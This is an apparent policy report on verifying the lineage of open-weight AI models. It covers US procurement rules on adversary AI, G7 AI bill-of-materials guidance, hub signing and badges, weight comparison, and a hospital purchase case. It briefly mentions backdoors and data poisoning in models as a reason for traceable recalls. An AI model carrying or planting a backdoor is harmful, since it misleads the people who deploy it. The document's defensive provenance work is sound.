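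GSA's draft clause has the same weakness. The March version would have prohibited foreign AI, including components from non-US companies, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) reports that the June version apparently drops this ban but still rules out models that an adversary government develops, manages or operates. Contractors would have to disclose every language model they use within 120 days of starting work, unless the contract sets another date. They could show care in choosing suppliers by getting assurances from them. A contractor could therefore collect every assurance without anyone having hashed a checkpoint. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement submitted its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*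 (2026).

The No Adversarial AI Act would require a federal council to publish a list of the developers it covers, according to ExecutiveGov. Agencies would still need to find out whether a model with an unfamiliar name came from a listed developer. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), the bill's sponsor still described what it would do "if passed".

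The disclosure rule would reach beyond government suppliers. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, would have to say so on their websites. Airbnb knows which model it uses, but a company that buys a chatbot might publish the wrong answer in good faith if the supplier built it on a stranger's merged model.

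In a joint report on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China found that much American use of Chinese open-weight models "is hard to track", because people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) highlights the framework's advice to document data, design, model development and outputs for traceability. Also in 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that software bills of materials should include AI models and the data they depend on.

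On 12 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) issued more specific guidance, listing the minimum contents of a bill of materials for AI. Cybersecurity agencies from all seven countries, including CISA, published the list in collaboration with the European Commission. Its elements "are not mandatory", although some countries may require a few of them under other laws. CISA treats the list as a supplement to its general one, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). On 29 July, CISA and partner agencies replaced the older general list with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

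For the volunteer's 4-bit model, the main G7 entries on origin could look like this:

| G7 element | Entry for `example-8b-clinic-Q4` |
|---|---|
| Model hash value and algorithm | e093fa..., SHA-256 |
| Model producer | The laboratory, the company and the volunteer |
| Model licence | Link to the licence |
| Model description | "Fine-tuned from example-8b, then quantized to 4 bits" |
| Signature of the list's author | The volunteer's |

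The G7 list puts a model's lineage in its description, alongside its abilities and limitations, and the description doesn't have to include the parent's digest. An author could satisfy the list with the same vague name that model cards already contain. The G7 format also lets the author list the parent as a separate component with its own digest, then use another element to record that the model is "largely derived" from the parent. A buyer who adopts the G7 list should ask for both.

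It also matters who signed the list. Whoever writes the list signs it, and the G7 guidance allows that to be someone other than the model's producer. A list signed by an outsider may be useful, but it gives only the outsider's account.

American defence contractors may eventually face binding rules on AI security. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes section 1513 of the defence act, which requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI and apply it to contractors. The framework must cover data poisoning and tampering, so a requirement for signed lineage would fit within it. The Pentagon must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down, and its leadership has so far put speed first.

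### Five requirements, from light to heavy

| Requirement | Who pays | What it would catch | What it would miss | How an uploader could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label declared base models as unverified | The hub, once | Nothing directly, though fewer readers would mistake a claim for evidence | All false and missing declarations | Leave the base model out |
| Sign every upload by default | The hub | Changes to the files after upload | Changes before upload, and false declarations | Use another site |
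| Require major publishers to sign releases | The publishers | Altered copies and impostors, if downloaders check | Anything wrong with derived models | Stay too small to count as major |
| Refuse a "derived from" badge unless the parent's digest checks out | Uploaders and the hub | Mistyped, deleted or ambiguous parents | A digest copied from the wrong model, unless the hub also compares weights | Publish without the badge |
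| Demand hardware attestation for defined uses | Uploaders, then buyers through higher prices | False statements about the recorded steps | A starting checkpoint that nobody has identified, and training on another model's outputs | Sell to someone who doesn't ask |

A hub could introduce the label immediately, with wording as simple as "Base model, according to the uploader." But if the same words appear on more than half a million pages, people will soon stop reading them, so the label will be most useful once some models have stronger evidence of their base model than the uploader's word.

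Signing models by default would take a hub little extra work. Users uploaded 1.15 million models to Hugging Face in 2025, or about 3,150 a day, and the site already computes SHA-256 digests for their weights. It would also need to sign a manifest and log the signature, much as Kaggle's prototype does.

Large publishers are few, but their signatures are especially important because even careful developers who build on Llama and Qwen can't complete their chains of records unless Meta and Alibaba sign. A hub that requires major publishers to sign could define "major" by the number of derived models, for example more than 100. Enforcing the requirement would be harder, since no hub wants to turn Qwen away. Large customers could insist on signatures more easily, and IBM and NVIDIA have shown that signing is feasible.

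The badge needs the most careful design. Suppose the volunteer asks for a badge saying that their model comes from 7d2b19. The hub can confirm that the parent exists by looking up that digest among its files. But anyone can copy a digest, so a badge based on the lookup alone would make false claims look official, which is worse than having no badge.

The hub should therefore also compare the model's weights with those of its declared parent. It already stores both and needs to test only the pair the uploader named. If a comparison takes one machine a minute, checking all 568,496 models that declared a base in August 2025 would take about 9,500 hours, or ten days on 40 machines. The badge could then read "weights consistent with the declared parent". Some honest merges and heavily altered models would fail, but their makers should still be able to publish them without the badge.

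Hardware attestation makes sense only for a few uses, such as a fine-tune for a defence system, where renting a machine for a few hours adds little to the total cost. The tools for recording a fine-tune are still prototypes. If a regulator made them compulsory now, officials would probably spend most of their time granting waivers. The regulator would do better to accept a hardware record as one way to meet a requirement and an independent audit as another.

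A hub's rules apply only on its own site, so an uploader who dislikes them can move to ModelScope, Alibaba's hub, or share a torrent. That is a good reason to keep the hub's compulsory rules light and put the strict ones in buyers' contracts, which can cover a file wherever it came from.

### One purchase with a gap in the chain

A hospital wants to use the volunteer's `example-8b-clinic-Q4` to summarise patients' notes. The laboratory signed `example-8b`. The volunteer signed a statement that the 4-bit file e093fa came from 7d2b19. The company that made the fine-tune in between signed nothing, but its checkpoint is still on its official account, and the model card names `example-8b`.

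The hospital can start by making sure it doesn't have to trust the volunteer. It downloads the company's checkpoint, confirms that the digest is 7d2b19, and quantizes the model itself, which takes minutes on an ordinary processor.

That leaves the company's unsigned claim. The hospital compares 7d2b19 with the laboratory's signed release. Suppose that 50 out of every 1,000 such claims are false, and that the comparison performs as Cisco's kit did in its own test:

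| | Weights match | Weights don't match |
|---|---|---|
| 950 true claims | 899 | 51 |
| 50 false claims | 1 | 49 |

If the weights match, the chance that the company's claim is false falls from one in 20 to about one in 900. If they don't match, the chance rises to about one in two. A failed comparison is therefore a reason to stop and ask the company questions, but not to accuse it of lying.

The figure of one in 900 applies to false claims about unrelated models. If the company really started from somebody's non-commercial fine-tune of `example-8b`, the weights would still match. The right decision depends on what the hospital needs:

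| What the hospital needs | Decision |
|---|---|
| To try the model on invented notes, on an isolated machine | Accept the volunteer's file, and record its digest |
| To use it on real notes, and to hear about flaws found in `example-8b` | Accept the hospital's own 4-bit version if the weights match, after the usual clinical tests |
| To meet a contract that forbids any link to DeepSeek | Refuse until the company signs a full account of the models and data it used |

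For the stated purpose, the hospital should accept the model with a weight comparison. It should also ask the company to sign a statement about the base model, which would take a few minutes and give the hospital someone to hold responsible.

Under the DeepSeek ban, the company's statement would not be enough. The laboratory would also have to make a similar statement about `example-8b`, because the company can't know how the laboratory trained it. If either refuses, the hospital should choose another model.

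### What stricter rules would gain

Recalls would gain the most. Suppose the laboratory finds a backdoor in `example-8b`, and 1,000 models on a hub are two steps removed from it. If each step has a 68.5% chance of being on record, as in Chen and colleagues' sample of popular models, a search will find

1,000 × 0.685² = 469

and miss more than half. With a signed parent digest at every step, the hub could find all 1,000 and warn their owners the same day.

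Signed records also make it easier to assign blame fairly. If the hospital's model fails because of the company's fine-tuning, the laboratory can show what it released. Without records, each party can blame another, and the hospital may never find out what went wrong.

### What they would cost

A signing requirement would burden volunteers more than companies. A company with a release team can automate signing in an afternoon, while a volunteer who quantizes models might stop uploading them. This is a strong argument against making uploaders sign by hand, but it barely applies if the hub signs.

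Anonymity is a harder problem because some uploaders have good reasons to hide their names, such as an employer who disapproves or a government that might punish them. A hub that signs for them can keep their email addresses out of Sigstore's public log by putting only the account name in the certificate, as Kaggle's prototype does. Requiring legal names would drive away many honest people, and a determined fraudster could still use a stolen identity.

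Using lineage records for political ends could also discourage companies from reporting their base models honestly. Officials could use the same records that help a hospital find a flawed model to find every company that uses a Chinese one. Reuters describes the disclosure plan as a way to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning it. If companies lose customers by naming Qwen, some will stop naming it or buy from suppliers who don't mention it. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, wants lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, partly because they lower costs (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Lawmakers who want accurate records should punish false statements much more severely than the use of an unpopular base model.

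Finally, someone has to decide whose signatures to accept. If a hub keeps the only list of accepted publishers, it can shut out a rival or a newcomer, and governments can put pressure on that one hub. Open formats reduce that power because a buyer, such as a hospital, can keep its own list and check signatures without the hub. Compulsory hardware attestation would give similar power to Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, and a buyer couldn't avoid it in the same way because it can't issue certificates for another company's chips.
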